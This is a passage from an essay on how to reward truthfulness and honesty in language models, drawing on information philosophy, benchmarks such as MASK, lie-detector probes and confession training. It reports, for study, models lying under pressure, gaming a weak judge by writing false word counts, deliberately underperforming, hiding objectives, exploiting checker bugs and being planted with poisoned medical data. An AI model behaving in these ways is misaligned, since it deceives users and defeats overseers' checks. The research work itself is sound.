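Random grading errors narrow the gap between the models but leave the truthful one ahead. The truthful model loses under the grader with misconceptions, and further training would teach it the grader's mistakes. Adding graders helps only against random errors. When three graders decide by majority, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8% if their errors are independent, but stays at 10% if they all believe the same myths.

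Penalizing wrong answers does not make the true answer score best either when most graders are mistaken. Suppose that 70% of graders believe the capital of Australia is Sydney and 30% believe it is Canberra, and that an accepted answer earns one point and a rejected answer loses one. The expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for "Sydney", 0 for "I don't know", and −0.4 for "Canberra". A model maximizes this reward by always answering "Sydney", whereas likelihood training on a corpus with the same proportions would still give "Canberra" a probability of 30%. Raising the penalty to 3 makes "I don't know" the best reply, but "Canberra" still scores lowest, at −1.8.

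### Outcomes of forecasts

If a model forecasts on Monday that the wind will blow from the west on Tuesday, a misconception shared by the graders cannot make the forecast come true. The model also cannot have copied the outcome from its training text. These are large advantages over an answer key, but someone still has to record the wind correctly, and a grader who relies on a news report is still trusting a document.

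Outcomes arrive late, and many questions never get one. Later events will rarely settle who founded a town in 1816, for example. A single outcome is also weak evidence about whether a stated probability was right, because a forecast of 70% is compatible with either result. The grader therefore needs many forecasts and a proper scoring rule.

A forecast can also influence its own outcome. Floridi notes that people sometimes change a situation by describing it, and gives the example of Bill Gates confessing that Microsoft's shares are overvalued. A language model with millions of users might have a similar effect on a share price or a bank. A reward for accurate forecasts would give the model as much credit for a prediction that caused an event as for one that only anticipated it.

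### Formal proof

In mathematics, a grader can come much closer to localised omniscience. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct.

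Part of the certification concerned the proof itself. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several independently written programs then checked every step. Two of these programs are mathematically guaranteed never to accept an invalid proof, provided that set theory is sound.

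Joachim Breitner made one of the two. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that people had found a spate of bugs in Lean's checkers earlier in the year. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner had not seen one try this without being asked to. Checkers with different code are unlikely to have the same bug, so adding graders helps here, unlike with judges that learned from the same web text.

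The rest of the certification concerned the statement. Experts had already vetted the version of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported on it 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody had tailored it to the proof. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement.

These checks establish that the code proves the formal statement. People had to read the statement to judge whether it matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how a formal statement can be wrong. Its example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The formal version uses Lean's natural numbers, which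 include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

Nobody can prove a false statement, so a mistake that makes the statement false would come to light. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more of a problem for a reward, because its proof will pass. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Still, a grader that checked only whether the code compiled would give all 38 full marks.

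Checking the statement can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. One blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. A developer can avoid much of the risk by settling on a vetted statement before the model starts work, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis.

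On the usual view, mathematical truths hold in every possible situation, so Floridi's measure gives a theorem the same vacuity as a tautology and an informativeness of 0. In mathematics, where the reference is most reliable, a developer would therefore need some other measure of how much a reader learns from an answer.

### Floridi's correctness theory of truth

Floridi (2011) asks what it means for information to be true. His main example is "The beer is in the fridge," which he converts into a question and an answer, "Is the beer in the fridge? Yes." The sentence is true if "yes" is the correct answer, and "yes" is correct if the question and answer together form an adequate model of the fridge and its contents. The model is adequate if somebody upstairs can use it to learn what they would have learned by opening the fridge. If the beer is somewhere else, using the model and opening the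 fridge lead to different results, and the sentence is false.

Floridi starts with content he assumes to be true and works out what its truth consists in, so his theory does not tell a grader which answers are true. It does imply that to test an answer, a grader needs a second way of finding out about the situation the answer describes, such as seeing the outcome of a forecast or looking in the fridge. Using a judge that learned from the same web pages as the model is closer to checking a newspaper against a second copy of it.

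The second route need not end at the bare facts. In Floridi's view, people always compare one model with another, such as a sentence with what they see in the fridge, or with the word of somebody who has looked. Floridi argues that this does not make truth depend on what people accept, because the situation limits which models work, much as a lock limits which keys will open it. Even if most people believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, somebody who went there to watch the Australian parliament would not find it. In training, however, this limit has an effect only if somebody tests the reference against something other than more text.

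### A legal duty to tell the truth

Developers currently choose most references themselves. Wachter and colleagues consider this dangerous because of what they call careless speech, meaning confident and plausible answers with subtle errors, oversimplifications or bias. They argue that the harm to science, education and public debate builds up slowly, so a law that requires a specific injury usually won't cover it.

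A 2024 survey of European Union law found few duties to tell the truth, and these mostly applied to particular professions, sectors or public bodies. The AI Act required chatbots to identify themselves as such, but this doesn't help users judge whether an answer is true. The survey's most promising precedent was a German case in which the chairman of a food supplement company sued Google because its search box suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" after his name. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in his favour in 2013, although it knew that the suggestions only reflected other people's searches. Google had to act once somebody reported a violation but did not have to filter suggestions in advance. The ruling also depended on damage to a reputation, so it might not cover a harmless-looking error about history.

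Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty for providers of language models to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to align their models with "ground truth", draw on plural and representative sources, and report publicly on how they did so. They would have to consult local stakeholders on contentious topics. The public would take part in decisions about fine-tuning, and no single company or government would decide what counts as true.

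Wachter and colleagues object to models that treat truth as a matter of frequency and majority opinion, but the representative sample of sources in their proposal can reproduce the majority's mistakes. If 70% of texts name Sydney as Australia's capital, so will about 70% of a representative sample. A regulator would need to give more weight to sources with their own access to the facts, such as the records of the Australian parliament. Open processes seem better suited to deciding which sources deserve trust and which topics are really in dispute than to answering factual questions.

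### Contested, vague and evaluative claims

Li, Yi and Chen (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that what developers call accuracy is usually agreement with a chosen dataset. They worry that high accuracy scores will lead users to trust a model too much. Their list of hallucinations includes the "consensus illusion", in which an answer presents one view of a disputed matter as if everyone shared it. Such an answer gets full marks if the dataset contains only that view.

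This is a good reason to be careful with disputed topics, but most false answers are not about them. Li and colleagues mention a Norwegian user whom ChatGPT falsely described as having murdered his children. That claim is false on any theory of truth, but it is difficult to grade because a dataset of public facts will probably have no entry for a private person.

Grading a vague claim requires deciding how precise it must be. Floridi observes that snow, milk and teeth are all white, but that this doesn't make them the same colour. Somebody choosing paint for a living room may treat them as the same, while a dentist matching a replacement tooth may not. He concludes that a question has a correct answer only relative to its context, its purpose and its level of detail. The numerical ranges in SimpleQA Verified set that level of detail. A user with a different purpose might need a narrower range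 or accept a wider one.

Floridi treats moral claims similarly. He counts both "rape is morally wrong" and "Watson is Sherlock Holmes' best friend" as information, and says that people check each against a suitable body of other content. Everybody agrees which stories to consult about Sherlock Holmes, but people who disagree about euthanasia often also disagree about which moral framework to consult, so a developer who stores one answer as the reference has taken a side. The veridicality thesis requires information to be true but doesn't determine which moral claims are true.

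A grader can still score the factual claims in an answer about euthanasia, such as what the law permits, what each side argues and how many people hold each view. VeriScore, the claim-checking metric described earlier, leaves out opinions. This means a model could add any moral verdict without affecting its truthfulness score, so a developer who cares about those verdicts needs a separate objective for them.

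## Honesty, belief and answers that are true by luck

A grader with a perfect answer key can tell that an answer is true, but not why the model gave it. Suppose the wind is blowing from the west and a model says so. The grader gives the answer full marks whether the model read a weather station's report, says "west" to everyone who asks about the wind, or believes the wind is from the north and said "west" because the user was hoping for it.

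An answer depends on the world by way of what the model believes:

fact → belief → statement

A model's *reliability* is how well its beliefs match the facts, and its honesty is how well its statements match its beliefs. A truthfulness score compares the statements directly with the facts, so it doesn't measure either one separately.

On yes-or-no questions, two faults can cancel each other out. If a model's beliefs are true with probability r, and its statements match its beliefs with probability h whether or not those beliefs are true, then

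P(statement is true) = r × h + (1 − r) × (1 − h)

A model that has true beliefs 90% of the time and is honest 80% of the time scores 74%. So does a model that is honest 90% of the time but has true beliefs only 80% of the time, although its main problem is ignorance rather than dishonesty.

The formula also shows when honesty helps. If 90% of a model's beliefs are true, raising its honesty by ten percentage points raises its truthfulness by eight. If half are true, the same increase has no effect, and if 40% are true, it lowers truthfulness by two points. Honesty training could therefore make a model less truthful on questions about which it mostly believes popular myths.

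### Sincere errors and lies that happen to be true

The myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains gives four combinations of belief and statement.

| What the model believes | What it states | Honest? | Information, if information must be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use the whole brain | People use the whole brain | Yes | Yes |
| The myth | The myth | Yes | No |
| People use the whole brain | The myth | No | No |
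| The myth | People use the whole brain | No | Yes |

If alethic neutrality is correct, all four statements are information. If the veridicality thesis is correct, the sincere error is honest but not information, and the lie that happens to be true is information but not honest.

A reward for true statements would give credit for accidental truths and none for sincere errors. This doesn't encourage lying, because a model cannot plan to be right by accident. If it thinks a claim is more likely true than false, asserting the claim gives it the better chance of a reward. The incentive changes if the grader has a misconception that the model doesn't share. A model that knows Canberra is the capital of Australia will get more reward for answering "Sydney" if the grader thinks Sydney is the capital. A truthfulness reward with a faulty reference can therefore teach dishonesty as well as error.

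### Dretske's condition

Floridi's definition lets a lucky guess count as information, because it requires only that the content be true. Dretske's is stricter. According to *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske’s Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal carries the information that something is so if

P(it is so | the signal and k) = 1, and P(it is so | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows. Someone who knows that the wind is either in the west or in the north can learn that it is in the west from the statement "It isn't in the north." Someone without that knowledge can't. The second half of the condition excludes tautologies, as Floridi does, and also anything the receiver knew already.

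Dretske built his account of knowledge on this condition. He held that a person knows something if they believe it and the information that it is so causes or sustains the belief (Jaeger 2004). A person who guesses the wind direction correctly does not know it, because no information about the wind produced the guess.

The condition also applies to lies that happen to be true. Suppose the model that believes the brain myth tells a user that people use the whole brain, because the user wants to hear it. The model would have said the same if people used only a tenth, so its statement is no evidence about brains and, on Dretske's account, carries no information about them.

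Suppose the right answer to 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions is "yes". A model that always says "yes" is 90% accurate, and 90% of its answers count as information under Floridi's definition. But a listener who knows the proportions learns nothing from any of them, because the probability that "yes" is right is still 90% after the model's answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Chance that "yes" is right | Chance that "no" is right | Bits per question |
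|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 90% | 90% | never says "no" | 0 |
| Right 90% of the time, whichever answer is correct | 90% | 98.8% | 50% | 0.21 |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.47 |
| Always wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.47 |

The last column gives Shannon's measure of how much a reply reduces the listener's uncertainty on average. The listener starts with H₂(0.9) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each question, so only a model that scores 0.47 bits removes all of it. The first two models have the same accuracy, but only one of them reduces the listener's uncertainty.

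A model that is always wrong removes as much uncertainty as one that is always right, provided the listener knows to reverse its answers. Most users don't know to do this, so a developer who rewards a model for the number of bits of information it provides should also reward accuracy.

### Tests that vary the fact

The always-yes model fails because its answer would be the same if the fact were different. A tester can check whether a model's answer changes with the fact, for example by writing pairs of similarly worded questions with opposite answers and giving credit only when the model gets both right. The always-yes model scores 0% on this test, and a model that guesses at random scores 25%. The model that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of question scores 81% if its errors are independent.

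The true and false versions in each pair should not differ in length, tone or the number of negative words, because a model can pass many tests about myths by recognising the style of a correction.

How far a tester can vary the fact depends on where the model gets it. The wind changes by itself, so the tester can ask again the next day. If the answer is in a document, the tester can edit the document, though this only shows whether the answer depends on the document, not whether the document is right. The tester can't change a fact like the capital of Australia, and when a model answers from memory, its answer depends on the world only through the people who wrote its training text. For a memorised fact, the closest substitute is to train another model on altered text, as Krestnikov did with Wikipedia paragraphs.

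The same tests can locate a fault in the chain if the tester also asks the model neutrally what it thinks. If the neutral answer changes with the fact but the answer to the user does not, the model is dishonest. If neither answer changes, the model is ignorant, and rewarding honesty will not help.

### Is a probability of 1 too strict?

The second model in the table is useful, but under Dretske's condition its answers carry no information about the right answer, because a "yes" has a 1.2% chance of being wrong. Doorbells and thermometers don't quite meet the condition, and no language model does either, except perhaps in narrow cases such as passing on a proof checker's result.

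Suppes, in *Probability and information*, praised Dretske's book, but his central objection was that Dretske was mistaken to require a probability of 1. He did not consider the mistake fatal to the general plan.

Dretske had reasons for being strict. If a signal carries the information that it is hot and the information that it is rainy, it should presumably carry the information that it is hot and rainy. With a threshold of 90% it might not, since two independent claims that are each 90% likely to be true are only 81% likely to both be true. In a long answer with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, there is only a 36% chance that all of them are. Information should also survive being passed on. If a model's beliefs are 95% reliable and its statements are 95% honest, its yes-or-no answers are only 90.5% likely to be true, and each person who repeats them may introduce more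 errors.

A lower threshold has these drawbacks, but they also arise because sources are unreliable, and a definition that requires certainty doesn't make the sources more reliable. A user who reads 20 claims should expect one to be wrong.

*Natural Information Without Truth* compares Dretske's view with Scarantino and Piccinini's weaker condition, on which a doorbell's ring carries information about a visitor because it makes a visitor more probable. The always-yes model still conveys nothing on this condition, because its "yes" leaves the probability that the correct answer is "yes" at 90%. The second model's "yes" raises that probability to 98.8%. Its "no" raises the probability that the correct answer is "no" from 10% to 50%, so it carries information even though it is right only half the time. Alternatively, one could keep Dretske's requirement of certainty but change what the signal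 is about, so that a "yes" carries the information that there is a 98.8% chance the correct answer is "yes".

Each replacement has a drawback for anyone who thinks information must be true. The weaker condition does not guarantee truth as the strict one does, since a "yes" answer raises the probability that "yes" is correct even when the answer is wrong. This matters less for a truthfulness objective than for a theory of knowledge, because a grader can check separately whether an answer is true and whether the model's answers vary with the facts.

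The check on whether answers vary with the facts uses a model's record on many questions, so its result depends on how the tester groups them. For example, a model may be right about 99% of capital cities and 20% of obscure birthdays. Grouping the two together gives too little credit to a sound answer about a capital and too much to a guess about a birthday.

### Measuring belief by asking in different ways

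To score honesty, a developer needs to find out what the model believes. In MASK, Ren and colleagues infer this from the model's answers to neutral questions, which they compare with what it says under pressure.

MASK has about 1,500 examples, of which 500 are held back to show whether developers have trained on the public ones. Each example has a proposition with a gap in it (such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was {value}"), a verified answer (here, 11.4%), a neutral question, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate the answer. People wrote these pressure prompts because those written by language models were poor and contained giveaways such as "ABC Company". They avoided phrases such as "new evidence suggests", which might change the model's belief instead of leading it to contradict that belief.

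The tester asks the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, adds two indirect questions. A second model reads each reply and extracts the value it gives for the proposition, and an ordinary program compares the values. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic result agreed with their labels in 86.4% of cases.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. To check the labels, Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its statements had been true. Its admissions and denials matched MASK's labels 83.6% of the time.

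According to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, developers have reported MASK results for only a few newer models, so it is unclear whether larger models still tend to be less honest.

MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally, and treats the neutral statement as the model's belief. A model that told the same lie in both cases would therefore appear honest. One of the benchmark's six kinds of prompt, described in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), partly avoids this problem. The developer's instructions privately give the model a fact and encourage it to tell the user something else, so the tester doesn't need to ask what the model believes. A tester could also vary the fact in these prompts.

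MASK's main honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so evasive replies and the lack of a consistent belief both count in the model's favour. Training a model to raise this score might teach it to evade questions or to answer neutral questions differently each time. The scoring rule could also explain part of the finding that honesty falls as models get larger. Ren and colleagues found that larger models more often give consistent answers to neutral questions, so more of their answers can count as lies.

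Under Ren and colleagues' definition, a lie also requires an intention to make somebody accept the statement as true. They build this intention into the situations they give the model, for example by asking for a press statement, rather than checking for it in each reply. A model that writes a misleading press statement at a user's request has not deceived the user, but it has helped to deceive whoever reads the statement. Some developers may want to treat this as misuse rather than dishonesty.

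### Reading beliefs from internal states

Instead of relying on a model's output, a developer could try looking at the numbers inside the model. A *probe* is a small program that learns to predict from these numbers whether a statement is true. The probe would work as a lie detector if the model's output contradicted what its internal state indicated.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two kinds of probe, one of which they trained on statements labelled true or false about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. It classified 81% to 83% of a separate set of scientific facts correctly. They then inserted "not" or "doesn't" into such statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 labelled negative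 sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53% to 60%.

The other kind of probe, invented by Burns and colleagues in 2022, needs no labels. It looks at pairs made up of a statement and its denial, and learns to give each sentence a probability p such that this loss is small:

loss = (1 − p(statement) − p(denial))² + (the smaller of the two)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the sentences is true. The second stops the probe from giving every sentence a probability of 50%. Neither term depends on which sentence is true. In their own version of the experiment, Levinstein and Herrmann got a very low loss but an accuracy of 50% to 57%. One of their probes had learned to detect the word "not", giving sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and sentences with one an average of 0.04.

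More varied training sentences might fix this fault, but Levinstein and Herrmann think there is a more basic problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear to them, and among those statements, the true ones share many other properties that the false ones lack. A probe might detect whether a sentence is both true and easy to verify online, or whether most people believe it. Such a probe would do as well in training as one that detected truth, but it would go wrong on the questions where a lie detector is most needed.

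Even a probe that always detected the truth might not detect the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. By reversing everything the uncle says, the investor can make excellent forecasts that the uncle doesn't believe. Suppose a model believes Sydney is Australia's capital, and a probe trained on correct labels finds some pattern in the model's internal state that points to Canberra. If the model said Sydney was the capital, a lie detector using the probe would classify this sincere mistake as a lie.

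Using conditions from the philosopher Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann count a pattern as a representation only if it carries information about a property, the model uses it in its task, and it can be wrong. The uncle example fails the use condition because he buys shares based on his own forecasts. Ravfogel and colleagues provided evidence of use by shifting a truth signal inside Llama 3 8B, which changed the model's predictions. The last condition distinguishes belief, which must be capable of being false, from information in Dretske's sense, which cannot be false. For example, spots cannot mean measles if the patient doesn't have measles.

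Some philosophers doubt that language models have beliefs, for instance because developers train them only to predict words. Goldstein and Levinstein defend the view that the models represent the world, and Levinstein and Herrmann treat the question as empirical. A system trained for another purpose may still learn to keep track of the truth if doing so helps with that purpose. An honesty score requires some stable state in the model that affects its other answers and that a tester can compare with what the model says. Testers can look for such a state without settling whether language models have beliefs in general.

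### Testing the lie detectors

Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that testing a lie detector requires unambiguous examples of both honest and deceptive models. Such examples are harder to produce than they seem. Researchers often train a model to say something false, but a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. The training may instead have changed its belief or taught it to repeat the words by reflex.

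Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that models built for such tests often fail this requirement. Most of the seven families they surveyed showed only limited evidence of the beliefs the models were supposed to be lying about. Earlier results, good or bad, are therefore hard to interpret. A detector that failed to flag the claim about the green sky might have been right. The researchers built 13 models of their own and checked each model's hidden beliefs in the reasoning it wrote before answering.

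Probes still have trouble with unfamiliar material. In EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, all five simple probes tested rated lies as more honest than truths on at least one dataset unlike their training data. A developer who used such a probe as a reward would reward the model for lying on that kind of material. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that training against a lie detector can reduce deception under the right conditions, including a high detection rate, but can also lead to evasion.

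### Training models to be honest

Two simple methods modestly improved models' honesty on MASK, but neither came close to eliminating lies. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest and truthful, two small Llama 2 models' honesty scores rose by 12.2% and 8.8%. Adjusting the models' internal representations raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a broader comparison of ways to make models honest, summarised in the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*. It used 32 models designed to be dishonest in various ways, which were honest 27% of the time on average. Training them to respond honestly to prompts that encouraged deception, on subjects unrelated to the tests, raised the figure to 52%, and adding suitable prompts raised it to 65%. Because the models were designed to be dishonest, these percentages indicate how well the remedies work,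 not how often ordinary models lie.

The same comparison tested ways of detecting lies. It scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement, so guessing scores 0.5. Just asking the model whether its statement was truthful scored 0.82. The best method, asking a version of the model trained for honesty, scored 0.88. Probes and other methods that use the model's internal states scored lower than both.

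To make a model more honest, training examples need to come from situations in which it would otherwise have lied. If a model already answers correctly when asked whether elephants are larger than mice, there is no dishonesty to correct, so more practice at such questions does not train it to be more honest elsewhere.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) used only 770 examples to train models to admit factual errors, then questioned them about hidden objectives given in their instructions. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, this method identified almost perfectly which models had a hidden objective, with an F1 of 0.98, compared with 0 for the untrained GPT-4.1. The trained models still pursued their hidden objectives, but admitted to them when asked.

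Dishonesty may spread less readily. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning. This usually affected later behaviour in nearly the same way as training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted facts the models had learned made them only slightly more dishonest on unrelated matters. If this holds for larger models, a developer cannot assume that honesty is a single trait that a reward either strengthens or weakens.

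### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from everything else. The model answers the user, and a reward model scores the answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and style. The model then writes a confession, which lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any doubts. A separate judge scores the confession for accuracy and completeness. Admitting to a shortcut in the confession never lowers the answer's reward.

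OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, so the proportion of violations the model failed to admit depends on how often it broke its instructions. That proportion would be about one in eleven if the model broke them half the time, and nearly half if it broke them a tenth of the time.

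Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model that cheats on a task might still confess. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance, so cheating earns more reward on average. If a false confession would fool its judge half the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time. Verifying it is usually easy, because the model can point to the place where it cheated.

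In one experiment, OpenAI trained the model to write sentences of a given length, graded by a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge accepted the false count. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until they included nearly every violation.

In a later comparison by Barak and colleagues, training had little effect on confessions when the model had behaved well. When it had behaved badly, the trained model was more likely to report a failure outright, while the untrained model was more often unsure whether anything had gone wrong. This improvement is useful, but it may come from the model checking its work more carefully rather than becoming more willing to admit what it already knew. Results got worse on a test of whether models deliberately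 underperform. The model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers without explaining that it had done so to avoid a stated consequence of scoring well.

The confession reward is closer to measuring truthfulness than honesty, since it penalizes sincere mistakes in a confession as much as deliberate ones. Most of the failures were sincere, and OpenAI attributes them to ambiguous instructions or to errors that the model had not noticed. The reward comes closer to measuring honesty because confessions are about the model's own actions, which it is usually in a good position to know.

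The method also needs no answer key, because the evidence for what the model did is often in the conversation itself. This helps a judge assess the model's conduct, but not its claims about the world. For example, a judge can count the words in a sentence, but it cannot check from the conversation which way the wind was blowing. A judge with a misconception about the subject may reward the model for confessing to an error it didn't make.

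### True statements that mislead

A model can make only true statements that it believes and still leave its user with a false belief, because the user may draw a false conclusion from them.

Søe poses a dilemma for Floridi, who divides meaningful content into information, which is true, and misinformation and disinformation, which are false. Søe distinguishes the last two by intention. In Søe's example, a bank robber truthfully tells a police officer that the robber is "not far away". This is disinformation because he means to mislead the officer. If the officer repeats it to a colleague in good faith, it is misinformation, though still true. Floridi must therefore either deny that true statements can be misinformation or disinformation, or accept that such statements are information while equally misleading falsehoods are not. Søe thinks the first option would mean rewriting the whole literature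 on lying and misleading, and the second would make the theory incoherent.

Adding a rule that information must not mislead would not fix Floridi's definition, which requires information to be true. People can mislead with true statements through what Grice called implicature, something a speaker suggests without stating it. They can also suggest a truth by saying something false. If a sailor asks about the weather during a gale and somebody replies, "Perfect day for a little rowing boat," the sailor understands that it is dangerous to go out. Søe argues that this reply should count as information, but Floridi's definition would exclude it because the sentence is false.

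Floridi could reply by applying his thesis separately to what a speaker states and what the speaker suggests. The robber's statement that the wanted man is nearby is true, so it is information, but his suggestion that he is not that man is false, so it isn't. The sarcastic remark about the boat states something false and suggests something true, so only the suggestion is information. This reply removes much of the incoherence, but it means that a sentence alone does not determine what information a speaker conveys.

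The robber would pass most tests of honesty. MASK is deliberately limited to explicit falsehoods and leaves out lies of omission. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, objects that lie detectors based on internal states rest on the assumption that deceiving is the same as lying. In experiments with three open models, Berger found that some could reliably deceive with misleading statements that were not false. There is no obvious reason why a detector trained to recognise false statements would react to these. Anthropic also notes in its work on lie detectors that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

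A grader could deal with suggestion by listing the claims an answer implies and checking those too. It could also measure what the listener ends up believing. Suppose a sailor thinks the weather is as likely to be hot as cold, and as likely to be windy as still. It is hot and windy. A model replies, "It is hot." The sailor takes the silence about wind as a sign that the air is still, and lowers the probability of wind from 50% to 20%. On Lu's measure, the reply conveys log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit about the heat and log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.32 bits about the wind. The total is −0.32 bits, although the reply was true.

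Such a score depends on the listener. A sailor who drew no conclusion from the silence would have gained a full bit from the same reply. If the developer uses the score alone, it can also reward false statements. When ten people came to a meeting and the listener halves every number a model gives, assuming that models exaggerate, a reward based only on the listener's final belief would teach the model to say twenty. The developer would therefore still have to require the statement itself to be true.

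## Training data and rewards aimed at truth

A developer can try to make a model more truthful by changing its training text or by rewarding some of its answers over others. The veridicality thesis seems to support deleting false text. If a page that repeats the brain myth contains no information about brains, the developer might as well delete it.

The main objection to deleting the page is that it still contains true information about people. On Dretske's account, it can show what its writer believed or copied, and a model needs information about people's mistakes to correct them. The model would still learn about famous myths from true pages that debunk them, but it would lose the many errors that nobody has debunked. False text may also help a model learn to distinguish true from false. In the experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues, a model that had to learn all its parameters developed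 no signal for truth when every training sequence was true.

### Removing, labelling or keeping false text

In the corpus where 70% of the texts name Sydney as Australia's capital, a model trained on everything gives Canberra a probability of 30%. Deleting every false text would raise this to 100%, but the filter would need a reference for the correct answer, as a grader does. Any mistakes the filter makes carry over to the model. A filter that classifies 90% of both true and false texts correctly would keep 27 of every 30 true texts and 7 of every 70 false ones, raising Canberra's probability to 27/34, or 79%. A filter that kept only texts matching the majority answer would delete the true ones, and the model would give Sydney a probability of 100%.

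A developer can also keep the false texts and label them, for example by putting each page's web address before its text. The model then learns that a certain forum names Sydney as the capital of Australia. That claim about the forum is true, so it is information under either definition, even though the forum is wrong about the capital.

Labels also suit likelihood training because they help a model tell reference works from casual posts and predict each more accurately. But a user's question has no label. Without another clue to the source, the best prediction is still 30% for Canberra, so the developer has to add a trusted label to the question or correct the model's answers in later training.

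### Planted medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset to test what can happen when nobody removes false text. They found that even a small amount could produce models that endanger patients. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* points out that the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks. A developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the problem.

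The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that most medical terms in the dataset, The Pile, occur in research articles and abstracts from PubMed. Good sources for most of a subject evidently do not protect all of it. Terms related to depression and strokes are among the most frequent, while the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. A few dozen planted pages would be a very small share of the texts on depression but might outnumber the true ones on a rare drug. Krestnikov's experiments with contradictory corpora suggest that this matters most when the planted pages all make the same error. A developer should therefore worry about the share of false text on each topic, which can be high even if the share in the whole corpus is tiny.

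Alber and colleagues also propose a safeguard that doesn't change the training data. An algorithm checks the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of fixed relationships between medical concepts. This still requires a reference, but there is much less text to check in the answers than in the training data.

### Labelling text by source

Most research on source labels has aimed to speed up training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on documents preceded by their web addresses. The model matched an ordinary model's average test performance while using 33% less training data. Experiments with scrambled addresses showed that the labels helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Labels therefore don't have to mark a source as reliable, because the model can learn what each group of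 documents is like.

*Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained labels speed up training, while coarse ones make no noticeable difference. With a fine-grained label, a model needed 60 billion tokens to reach the performance that normally took 100 billion. A fine-grained quality score worked as a label, but combining it with the web address gave no lasting benefit. These gains are in general performance, and a well-written page can get a high quality score even if it is false.

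Training with labels can also make a model worse when the labels are absent. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages so that the researchers knew what kind of source had produced each text. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring hidden features of the source from a short text, presumably because the label had usually made this unnecessary. This is a serious drawback for a developer who hopes that a model will recognise a careful question and answer it as a reference work would, because people's questions are often short and never come with a label.

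### Learning which sources to trust

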